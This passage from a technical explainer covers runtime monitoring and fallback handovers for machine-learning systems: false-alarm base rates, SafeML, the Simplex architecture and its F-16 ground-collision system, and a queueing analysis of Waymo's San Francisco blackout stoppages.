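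Engineers can recalibrate the scores, but they need enough data to check the result near the threshold. By the rule of three, they need about 300 independent answers without an error to support a claim that such answers are wrong less than 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than 0.01%, they need about 30,000.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 decisions, and the monitor detects 99% of failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of good decisions. These numbers are illustrative. In a million decisions there are:

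- 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 99 and misses one
- 999,900 good decisions, of which 9,999 set off an alarm anyway

Each false alarm causes a nuisance trip, a switch to a degraded mode when nothing was wrong. If *r* is the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Here, 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or 0.98%, correspond to real errors. This is just below the 1% threshold from the previous example, so at those costs the system shouldn't hand over even when the alarm sounds. The 10,098 handovers would cost 50,490 and prevent errors costing 49,500. If an error cost 5,000 instead of 500, the same monitor would be well worth having.

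Lowering the false-alarm rate would greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Catching more failures would hardly change it, because the detector misses only one failure in the million frames. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 9% of alarms would be real, and at 0.01%, about half would be. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the rate from 1% to 0.01% if false alarms were independent, but the same glare usually affects successive frames. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the response to a real failure.

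The proportion of alarms that are real also depends on conditions. If the model fails once in 100 decisions in fog, half of the alarms in fog are real, even with the same monitor. A system that takes the weather into account can therefore respond more readily in fog than on a clear day. When the response is to ask a person, false alarms do further damage. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who receive too many prompts start to ignore them or click them away.

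### SafeML and Bayesian networks

A monitor can look for a change in the inputs as a whole instead of judging each decision. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this without knowing the right answers. During training, engineers record how the values of each input feature are distributed within each class. In service, the system collects a batch of inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the recorded one. The system keeps using the model if the distance is small, and switches to an alternative or alerts a person if it is large.

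One such measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Suppose 20% of the training pictures of empty doorways are darker than a certain brightness, but 65% of the latest batch are. If no other brightness gives a bigger gap, the distance is 0.45.

The distance is only a stand-in for accuracy. Aslansefat and colleagues used it to estimate the accuracy of five classifiers on a simple artificial dataset. For four of them, the estimate was within seven percentage points of the lowest measured accuracy. The fifth, a linear classifier that can't represent the pattern in that dataset, had an estimated accuracy of 77% but a lowest measured accuracy of 51%. Comparing inputs won't reveal that a model has learned the wrong rule, which can make it fail even on familiar inputs.

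The original method also doesn't specify how large a distance is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a systematic way to set this threshold and calculate how many samples the comparison needs, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes tuning the threshold as a challenge. Collecting the batch takes time too. For example, at ten pictures a second, a batch of 100 takes 10 seconds, during which a car at 78 km/h travels 217 m.

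*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines SafeML with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain variables and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. The paper simulates a platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a lead vehicle driven by a person. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and SafeML compares the colors in each picture with those in training pictures of the sign the network reported. If the comparison gives a *p*-value below 0.01, SafeML flags the picture as unfamiliar. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It then gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", which calls for a fallback mode.

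When the sign reader made a mistake and the vehicle was over the real speed limit, the Bayesian network without SafeML still gave "fully safe" the highest probability, 42%. With SafeML's flag, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, at 54% in most cases, even when speed and distance looked normal.

The demonstration covers only ten cases, so it can't show how often the method works. SafeML flagged eight of them, including two signs that the network had read correctly. The fallback state ranked highest in all eight flagged cases and in neither of the others, so a simple rule of falling back whenever SafeML raises a flag would have made the same choices. The researchers acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors, perhaps partly because it relies on color. Their example of a misread sign was dark and partly hidden, but a clear picture of a "30" sign has nearly the same colors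 as a clear picture of an "80". The paper is also inconsistent about whether one color channel or all three must look unusual to trigger the flag, which would affect the number of false alarms.

### How detectors cope with changing conditions

More recent tests suggest that monitoring a stream of inputs can work, but that the monitor's settings don't transfer easily. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison to the scores of classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Using a moving window of 100 inputs, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes the researchers introduced, after about 40 inputs on average. On the mixed traffic of a working service, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless engineers recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. The same increase would turn the 9,999 nuisance trips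 in the earlier example into about 54,000.

The changes in that test were also large, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The test measured whether the monitor detected the change, not whether the classifiers became less accurate. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) used naturally occurring differences between sets of images. A tool that checked each image separately was fast enough for real-time use but only modestly accurate. Because the image sets differed in several ways at once, the results don't show the effect of each one.

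Many changes in the inputs do no harm, so some researchers try to detect only those that make the model perform worse. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) samples plausible variants of the deployed model and measures how strongly they can disagree with it on new data. If they disagree much more than they did on held-out data, the method raises an alarm. It is proven to detect harmful changes, but only under certain assumptions about the change and the correct answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a continuously running statistical test that limits the chance of a false alarm and is designed to keep the average wait for a true one short. Both methods need a series of inputs before they can raise an alarm, so they can help an operator decide when to take a model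 out of service, but they can't catch the model's first error, such as failing to detect a passenger.

### A crop insurance system that refers almost everything

In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) studied a system for assessing the maize photographs that Kenyan smallholders take for an insurance scheme. The system hands over difficult cases one at a time. If it overlooks damage, a farmer with real losses gets no payout, while wrongly reporting damage leads to an unnecessary review.

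The system has two stages. First, a small model estimates from a photograph the probability that the crop is damaged. If the estimate is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for their main test, the system records the crop as healthy and stops. Otherwise it sends the photograph to an "expert", a second model that decides whether the damage comes from drought or weeds. An insurer can adjust the threshold to the relative costs of missing damage and referring a healthy crop, without retraining either model.

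The researchers then degraded the small model's photographs while the expert continued to receive clean ones.

| Small model's photographs | Referred to the expert | Damaged crops referred | Healthy crops recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| Blur and changed lighting | 91.2% | 98.7% | 29.5% |
| Sensor noise | 96.8% | 99.7% | 11.0% |

With sensor noise, the small model became almost useless for recognizing healthy crops, but it overlooked fewer damaged ones. Hagbe and colleagues call this a safe failure because the system responds to poor photographs by asking for a second opinion instead of confidently declaring damaged crops healthy. But noise also removed most of the efficiency that justified having two stages, since the expert could skip only 3.2% of cases, compared with 14.4% on clean photographs.

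The result is weaker evidence for the two-stage design than it first appears, because a single model tested for comparison also caught more damage under the same noise, up from 91.2% to 97.3%. The noise seems to have made both systems more likely to answer "damaged", and a different disturbance might have the opposite effect. In a second run, noise raised referrals from 86.4% to 92.6%, but the share of damaged crops referred fell from 97.8% to 97.6%. The system cannot signal that its photographs are poor. The researchers suggest basing referrals on the model's uncertainty instead, but they warn that uncertainty estimates may become unreliable in the conditions where referral matters most.

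A referral also helps only if the expert can diagnose the case correctly. This expert has no "healthy" output, so every healthy crop it receives gets a false diagnosis of damage. On clean photographs in the second run, 526 of the 955 healthy crops got one. When the researchers added sensor noise to the expert's own photographs, its F1 score for drought, which reflects both missed and false diagnoses and is 1 at best, fell from 0.89 to 0.57. With noise in both stages, the small model sent 92.3% of all cases to an expert that could no longer reliably tell drought from weeds.

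## Handing over to a simpler fallback controller

The crop insurance system hands difficult photographs to a second model, which noise can also mislead. A handover protects people better when the fallback is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, arranges a control system this way. With it, a vehicle can use a neural network that nobody can verify, and engineers can still prove that the vehicle won't do certain kinds of harm.

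### How Simplex divides the work

A Simplex system has three parts:

- The main controller, often called the high-performance or advanced controller, does the job well but may make mistakes. It can be a neural network.
- The fallback controller does something simpler, such as braking to a stop. Engineers verify it before deployment.
- The decision module checks each command from the main controller and gives control to the fallback if the command is too risky. Engineers verify this part as well.

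*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests Simplex on one-tenth-scale racing cars and compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive for as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident.

Engineers have to define exactly when to hand over to the fallback. A state describes the system at one moment, for example by its position and speed, and it is admissible if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that is two feet (60 cm) from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph (160 km/h). This state is admissible because the car hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system in admissible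 states from then on.

Let *x* be the current state, *u* the main controller's command and *w* a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from the range that the engineers have allowed for. Let *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the state that follows, and *R* a set of recoverable states that the fallback never leaves. The decision module accepts the command only if

*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *R* for every allowed *w*

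Suppose the system starts in *R*. If the decision module accepts the command, the check ensures that the next state is in *R*. If it rejects the command, the fallback keeps the system in *R*. Either way, the same argument applies at the next step, so the system never leaves *R*.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that because the safety proof assumes nothing about the main controller, engineers can change that controller, or make it more complex, without repeating the proof. They still want designers to have some confidence in the main controller and see Simplex as a supplement to that confidence.

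### Switching too late or too early

Suppose a driverless shuttle is heading straight for a wall. Its fallback brakes at 2 m/s², and its main controller chooses a new acceleration every half-second. At speed *v*, the shuttle needs *v*²/4 meters to stop, so its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it needs 25 m.

The main controller now commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². In the next half-second the shuttle would travel 5.1 m and reach 10.5 m/s, and it would then need another 27.6 m to stop. The decision module should therefore accept the command only if the wall is at least 32.7 m away.

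A decision module that checks only the current state switches too late. If the wall is 26 m away, the current state is recoverable, so the module lets the shuttle accelerate. Half a second later the wall is 20.9 m away and the shuttle needs 27.6 m to stop. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, and the shuttle still hits the wall at about 19 km/h.

Switching too early is safe but wastes performance. If the designers assume that the brakes manage only 1 m/s², as they might on ice, the module rejects the same command at any distance below 60.3 m. On a dry day, it then takes control from the main controller almost 28 m sooner than necessary. Musau and colleagues note that the easiest safe design is a decision module that always chooses the fallback, but this makes the main controller pointless.

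Designers therefore want *R* to be as large as they can prove it to be. The shuttle needs only one formula, but most systems are harder to analyze. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, which makes the check fast, but for complex systems the region they can prove may be far smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the fallback during operation and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill. The simulation becomes less accurate as the maneuver gets longer.

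### Switching back

The shuttle also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 31 m from the wall when the main controller begins sending repeated commands to accelerate. The decision module rejects them and the shuttle brakes for 1.5 seconds, which slows it to 7 m/s. The next command passes the check, so the shuttle accelerates for half a second, until a command fails the check and the shuttle brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this chatter can wear out machinery and make the ride unpleasant.

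As with the car that lost its lidar, the remedy is a stricter condition for returning to normal, which engineers call hysteresis. For example, they could require 10 m of spare distance before the main controller resumes. But a stricter condition can leave the system stuck. With that margin, the shuttle would stop 6 m from the wall and never move closer.

Another option is a minimum time in the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use one for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a sidewalk. The main controller learned by trial and error, while the fallback steers toward a point farther along the path. If the fallback takes over at time *t*₀, the main controller gets control back only when

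*t* ≥ *t*₀ + *T* and the predicted next state is in the safe region

where *T* is long enough for the fallback to stabilize the robot. The rule delays only the return to the main controller, never the switch to the fallback. Stability is a separate reason for the delay, because rapid switching can destabilize a robot even if each controller is stable by itself. In simulations, the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as established methods, but the field tests were only preliminary.

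### Checking each plan instead of proving the fallback

Engineers may want a fallback that is too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check during operation. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback adds a series of further commands that should lead to safety.
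3. The decision module predicts where the whole plan leads. If the system would stay safe indefinitely, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

A plan can guarantee safety indefinitely if it ends in a condition that stays safe, such as a parked car or aircraft flying away from each other. The system must start with one safe plan, but after that it always has one stored, so it stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense.

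This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control at every step if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

They first tested the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle without colliding. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected plans 10 times. All 12 robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just over the required 1.7.

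The other test used simulated F-16 aircraft that started around a circle and flew toward its center. The fallback was a set of neural networks that advise aircraft when to turn. They are compressed versions of a collision-avoidance system for drones, and most earlier analysis of that system covered only two aircraft at a time. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 m).

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the original system | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
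|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft (53 m) | 1,602 ft (488 m) |
| 4 | 5,342 ft (1,628 m) | 1,600 ft (488 m) |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft (457 m) |

With four aircraft, the original system was also safe, but it turned them much farther off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their direct routes. With 15, the aircraft circled the center as if it were a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

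These results don't show that an onboard computer could check the plans in time. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could look ahead 110 seconds for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for 15 if it simulated them one at a time. Flying straight across the circle takes about 112 seconds. An unfinished check wouldn't cause a collision, because the aircraft would follow their stored plan, but they might follow it for much of the flight.

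### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A full switch is sometimes a bigger change than safety requires. A safety filter looks for the safe command closest to the one that the main controller wants. In symbols, it chooses the *u* that minimizes

‖*u* − *u*_desired‖²

among the commands that keep the system in *R*. When the shuttle is 31 m from the wall and asks to accelerate at 1 m/s², ordinary Simplex brakes at 2 m/s². A filter could let it accelerate at 0.38 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.

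Half a second later, though, the shuttle would have no distance to spare and would have to brake fully. Practical filters avoid this jolt with barrier constraints, which let the safety margin shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Hobbs and colleagues say this gives a smoother response than switching but requires more computation. Mehmood and colleagues object that the calculation may find no solution, or a poor one, which would make the filter unsafe. Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan in that case.

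### Several controllers with their own fallbacks

A robot often has one controller that chooses destinations and another that steers. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) use a small rover to show why giving each controller an independent fallback isn't enough.

When the rover's battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends it back to the last power station it visited. Suppose the battery holds 100 units of energy and the return trip never takes more energy than the outward one. The planner must then turn the rover back slightly before it has used 50 units. But only the navigator's fallback guarantees a return trip that uses this little energy. The navigator's main controller might take a longer route and drain the battery, even though its steering looks safe.

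The navigator must therefore switch to its fallback whenever the planner does. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. They write a contract for each component, listing what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others, and check that every assumption matches a guarantee. Without contracts, engineers might have to analyze every combination of main controllers and fallbacks, which for 10 components means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Phan and colleagues used the contracts to prove that the rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle, though the proof doesn't cover moving obstacles.

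### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a Simplex-type system on F-16 fighters since 2014. The main controller here is the pilot, who can become disoriented or pass out during a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the maneuver and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

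Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor told him three times over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

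The engineers had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers judged that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still recover, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

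The requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because avoiding nuisance trips was so important. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and then it would protect nobody. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the system with lift doors, where designers can accept more false alarms because passengers can usually take the stairs.

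Public counts of the aircraft saved differ, partly because they cover different aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The first two counts come from organizations that developed the system with NASA.

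For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force pilots flew F-16s into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. A dozen saves is substantial against that record. But without flying hours for both periods, or a count of crashes that the system failed to prevent, the figures don't show what share of crashes it prevents. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, which is a claim about its capability and not a measured reduction.

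None of these sources includes a count of nuisance activations. The design requirements included recording data about every activation, so the Air Force should have the information. Until somebody publishes it, outsiders can judge the nuisance rate only from the 1.5-second criterion and from the fact that air forces keep buying the system. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the US Navy is about to add it to two more types of aircraft.

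Auto GCAS has an easier task than most fallbacks for AI components. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and one maneuver works in nearly every emergency. A driverless car has to deal with people who move unpredictably, and it may have no single response that is always safe.

### When the decision module has the wrong picture

The proof that a Simplex system never leaves *R* depends on the decision module having accurate information. Suppose the module assumes the shuttle can brake at 2 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². If the fallback starts braking from 10 m/s when the shuttle is 25 m from the wall, the shuttle hits it at 18 km/h, even though every check was correct according to the module's model. Engineers can allow for weaker brakes, but each allowance makes the module switch to the fallback earlier.

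Other road users are harder to model than brakes. Musau and colleagues calculate every position their car could reach in the next moments and check whether any overlaps with an obstacle. To predict where a rival car will be, they assume it keeps its speed and direction. If the rival brakes sharply, a maneuver that passed the check may still end in a collision. Mehmood and colleagues respond to a similar concern by noting that proofs made before deployment also need an accurate model. That is true, but it means both kinds of proof can fail if the model is wrong.

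Common-cause failures are another danger, and no improvement to the switching rule can fix them. If the decision module and the main controller rely on the same camera model and it misses a pedestrian, the module calculates that the road is clear and lets the shuttle drive on.

Even a conventional fallback can share inputs with the system it protects. On January 6, 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared over the sea. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a fault in the mission computer that kept him from seeing his flight path or working out his altitude. The aircraft didn't have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming its absence, because the system relies on data from the same computer and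 wouldn't have worked.

Auto GCAS is meant to stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed. If it had false information about which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers chose to lose the protection rather than risk causing a crash.

### Foundation models inside Simplex

Shared perception is a particular problem for systems that use foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many tasks. These include language models and models that interpret pictures. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting such models inside a Simplex system. The models may interpret a scene and suggest a plan, but a monitor determines whether the system may act on the plan. If it may not, the system can block or modify a single action, or hand over to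 a verified controller that, for example, makes a drone hover.

One proposal would turn the output of neural networks into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, so that a monitor can check rules such as a minimum distance. Each entry would include its source and how certain it is, and components would report "unknown" instead of guessing. Foundation models could also draft the monitor's rules, but independent software would have to check the drafts before use.

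Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the list can still be wrong. If a pedestrian is missing from it, a planner's calculations may be correct but based on a false picture of its surroundings. Engineers can use tests to set how much uncertainty triggers the fallback, but a threshold chosen this way has no formal guarantee. Some dangers also depend on facts that no sensor can observe, or take too long to calculate while the system is running. The paper is a research agenda with no experiment, so it doesn't show how well the combined design would work.

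### When the fallback isn't good enough

Simplex also works only if a safe fallback exists, and the automated car stranded in a construction site didn't have one. For tasks without a safe fallback, designers may have to rely on a person, who may not be ready to take over.

Even a fallback that prevents collisions may leave a vehicle unable to finish its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) point out that a car can drive safely while it skips a required checkpoint, enters a restricted area or uses up the fuel it needs for the rest of the trip. Their decision module predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission.

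They tested it in a highway simulator by feeding the car faulty mission commands, with 108 runs for each method. Without protection, the car completed 44% of its missions. Ordinary Simplex, which checked only driving safety, also achieved 44% and detected none of the faulty missions. The new module raised the success rate to 73% and cut the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

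Extending the prediction from one step to four raised the share of missions the car completed from 52% to 72% and cut its use of the fallback from about 17 times per run to about five. Longer predictions added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the module rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands. This rate rose as the prediction grew to six steps and then fell to 2% at eight, so it is hard to tell from this test how often false rejections would occur in practice.

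The fallback had already stepped in during all 30 missions that still failed, 24 of which involved a driving safety failure. It could only follow its lane cautiously and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was recovery, not detection, though the module detected the problem late or never in nine of the failures. They recommend a stronger fallback that can plan a new route. Such a fallback would be more complex and therefore harder to verify.

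## Planning for many units falling back at once

Many fallbacks leave a vehicle stopped until a person helps it. One stopped robotaxi is usually a small nuisance, but the vehicles in a fleet share the same remote staff, network and streets, so a fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when hundreds need it in the same hour. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

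### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops and, when unsure, to ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

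In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to the assistants rose far above their usual volume, the assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline combines the two filings with text messages from the mayor, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

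| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
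| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

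The regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them. A summary of a later hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. The 829 cars averaged about two stops each. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest manually, at least 63 times by SFCTA's count. Waymo adds that some of the 1,593 stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

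### What Waymo, the city and its critics concluded

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and it knew of only two cases in which first responders had moved a Waymo car. SFMTA counted at least four. It also found 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo car blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes these figures are far too low, because its staff were too busy to write everything down.

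Despite the 7,000 successful crossings, a fleet can still overwhelm its assistants if its cars ask for help at a small share of dark intersections.

Philip Koopman, who also analyzed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith suspected that the system for sorting and assigning requests was inadequate, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone then has to free them in the right order, which is hard if the operator treats each car as independent.

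CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another explanation, that the cars lost their cellular connection. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this and gives the volume of requests as the cause. Many cars must still have had a connection, since requests reached Waymo in large numbers. The cause matters because extra assistants can shorten a queue but can't help a car they can't contact.

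### How a backlog grows

A short calculation shows why the cars could cope for hours and then jam. Little's law relates three averages for any queue that has settled down:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the number of cars in the queue, *λ* is the number that join it per minute, and *W* is the number of minutes each one spends there. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and 50 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The assistants can then answer at most 50 requests a minute.

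If each car needs help after 30 minutes of driving and then stands still for one minute, it completes a cycle every 31 minutes. The fleet makes 1,000/31 ≈ 32 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. So *L* = 32 × 1, and about 32 cars are standing still at any moment.

If each car sends a request after 10 minutes of driving, the fleet would make 1,000/11 ≈ 91 requests a minute if nobody had to wait. The assistants can answer only 50 a minute, so the queue grows until enough cars are waiting to bring the request rate down to 50. Little's law also applies to the cars that are driving. Cars leave the queue at 50 a minute and drive for 10 minutes each, so 50 × 10 = 500 are moving. The other 500 stand still, each for 500/50 = 10 minutes.

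| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Time each one stands |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 48 | 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 750 | 15 minutes |

The threshold is a driving time of 19 minutes, at which the fleet makes exactly 50 requests a minute. With longer driving times, the operator sees almost no sign of trouble, though near the threshold a few more cars would wait than the table shows, because real requests arrive unevenly. With shorter ones, the number of stationary cars climbs steeply. If the driving time suddenly fell from 30 minutes to 10, over 300 cars would be standing still 10 minutes later. A real fleet could do worse, since a stopped car blocks others, which may then ask for help too.

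Waymo said at the March hearing that it had about 70 people on duty at any time to assist its whole fleet, according to CBS News. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles around the time of the blackout, according to a report in Cyprus Mail. That is roughly 36 cars per assistant, compared with 20 in the example. Outsiders can't work out Waymo's own tipping point without also knowing how long a typical request takes.

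### Remedies and their side effects

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they make fewer requests. At the hearing, it described a new system for deciding which problems to deal with first and more training for its emergency hotline staff. The example fleet helps to compare these measures with others.

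**Spare capacity.** If each car needs help every 10 minutes, the operator needs 91 assistants to prevent a backlog. On an ordinary day, 32 would be busy and 59 idle. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A backup center would need its own power and network, or the same disaster could disable both centers.

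Suppose one request in 10 is urgent and the assistants always take those first. The urgent cars then stand for about a minute instead of 10, while the others stand for 11. This triage helps ambulances get through and delays the other cars only slightly, but 500 cars are still standing in the road. The assistants must also know which car is blocking an ambulance, and during the blackout the city's dispatchers struggled to tell them.

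**Local authority to proceed.** If the cars handle half of the cases themselves, they ask for help every 20 minutes instead of every 10, and the number standing still falls from 500 to about 48. No other change to the example does as much for so little money. The drawback is that the car relies more on its own model in conditions where the model is least certain. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, so a car permitted to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop still has to recognize an officer in the intersection. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems that included intersections controlled by officers, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

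The earlier rule for declining to act, *p* > *C*/*L*, shows the same trade-off (in that rule, *L* is the loss from an error). *C*, the loss from asking a person, rises as the queue grows. If *C* is proportional to the delay, waiting 10 minutes instead of one makes the threshold 10 times as high. Under the rule, the car should then proceed at a probability of error that would normally make it ask. That may be unacceptable where an error could kill somebody, so the car needs another option, such as turning away from the intersection and parking.

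**Staggered withdrawal.** At one request per car every 10 minutes, 50 assistants can support 550 cars without a backlog. About 500 of those cars are driving at any moment, the same number as in a fleet of 1,000. The extra 450 cars therefore provide no more transport and only take up road space, so the operator should remove them early. But a recalled car may have to cross the same dark intersections to reach its depot, which may be why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Parking the cars first and recalling them in waves, as Waymo did, spreads out the requests. Withdrawal also leaves passengers without rides when they may have few alternatives. Both of the city's rail systems had cut their service that day.

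Operators of online services face the same problem when users send more requests than the servers can answer. If the servers accept everything, every answer is slow, and users' software makes the overload worse by resending requests. With load shedding, a service turns away some requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. A robotaxi operator could refuse new trips once the average wait for an assistant exceeds two minutes. After the sudden change described above, the example fleet would reach that limit in about two minutes. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after its requests began to surge. A low limit will sometimes shut down service because of a brief surge that would have cleared by itself.

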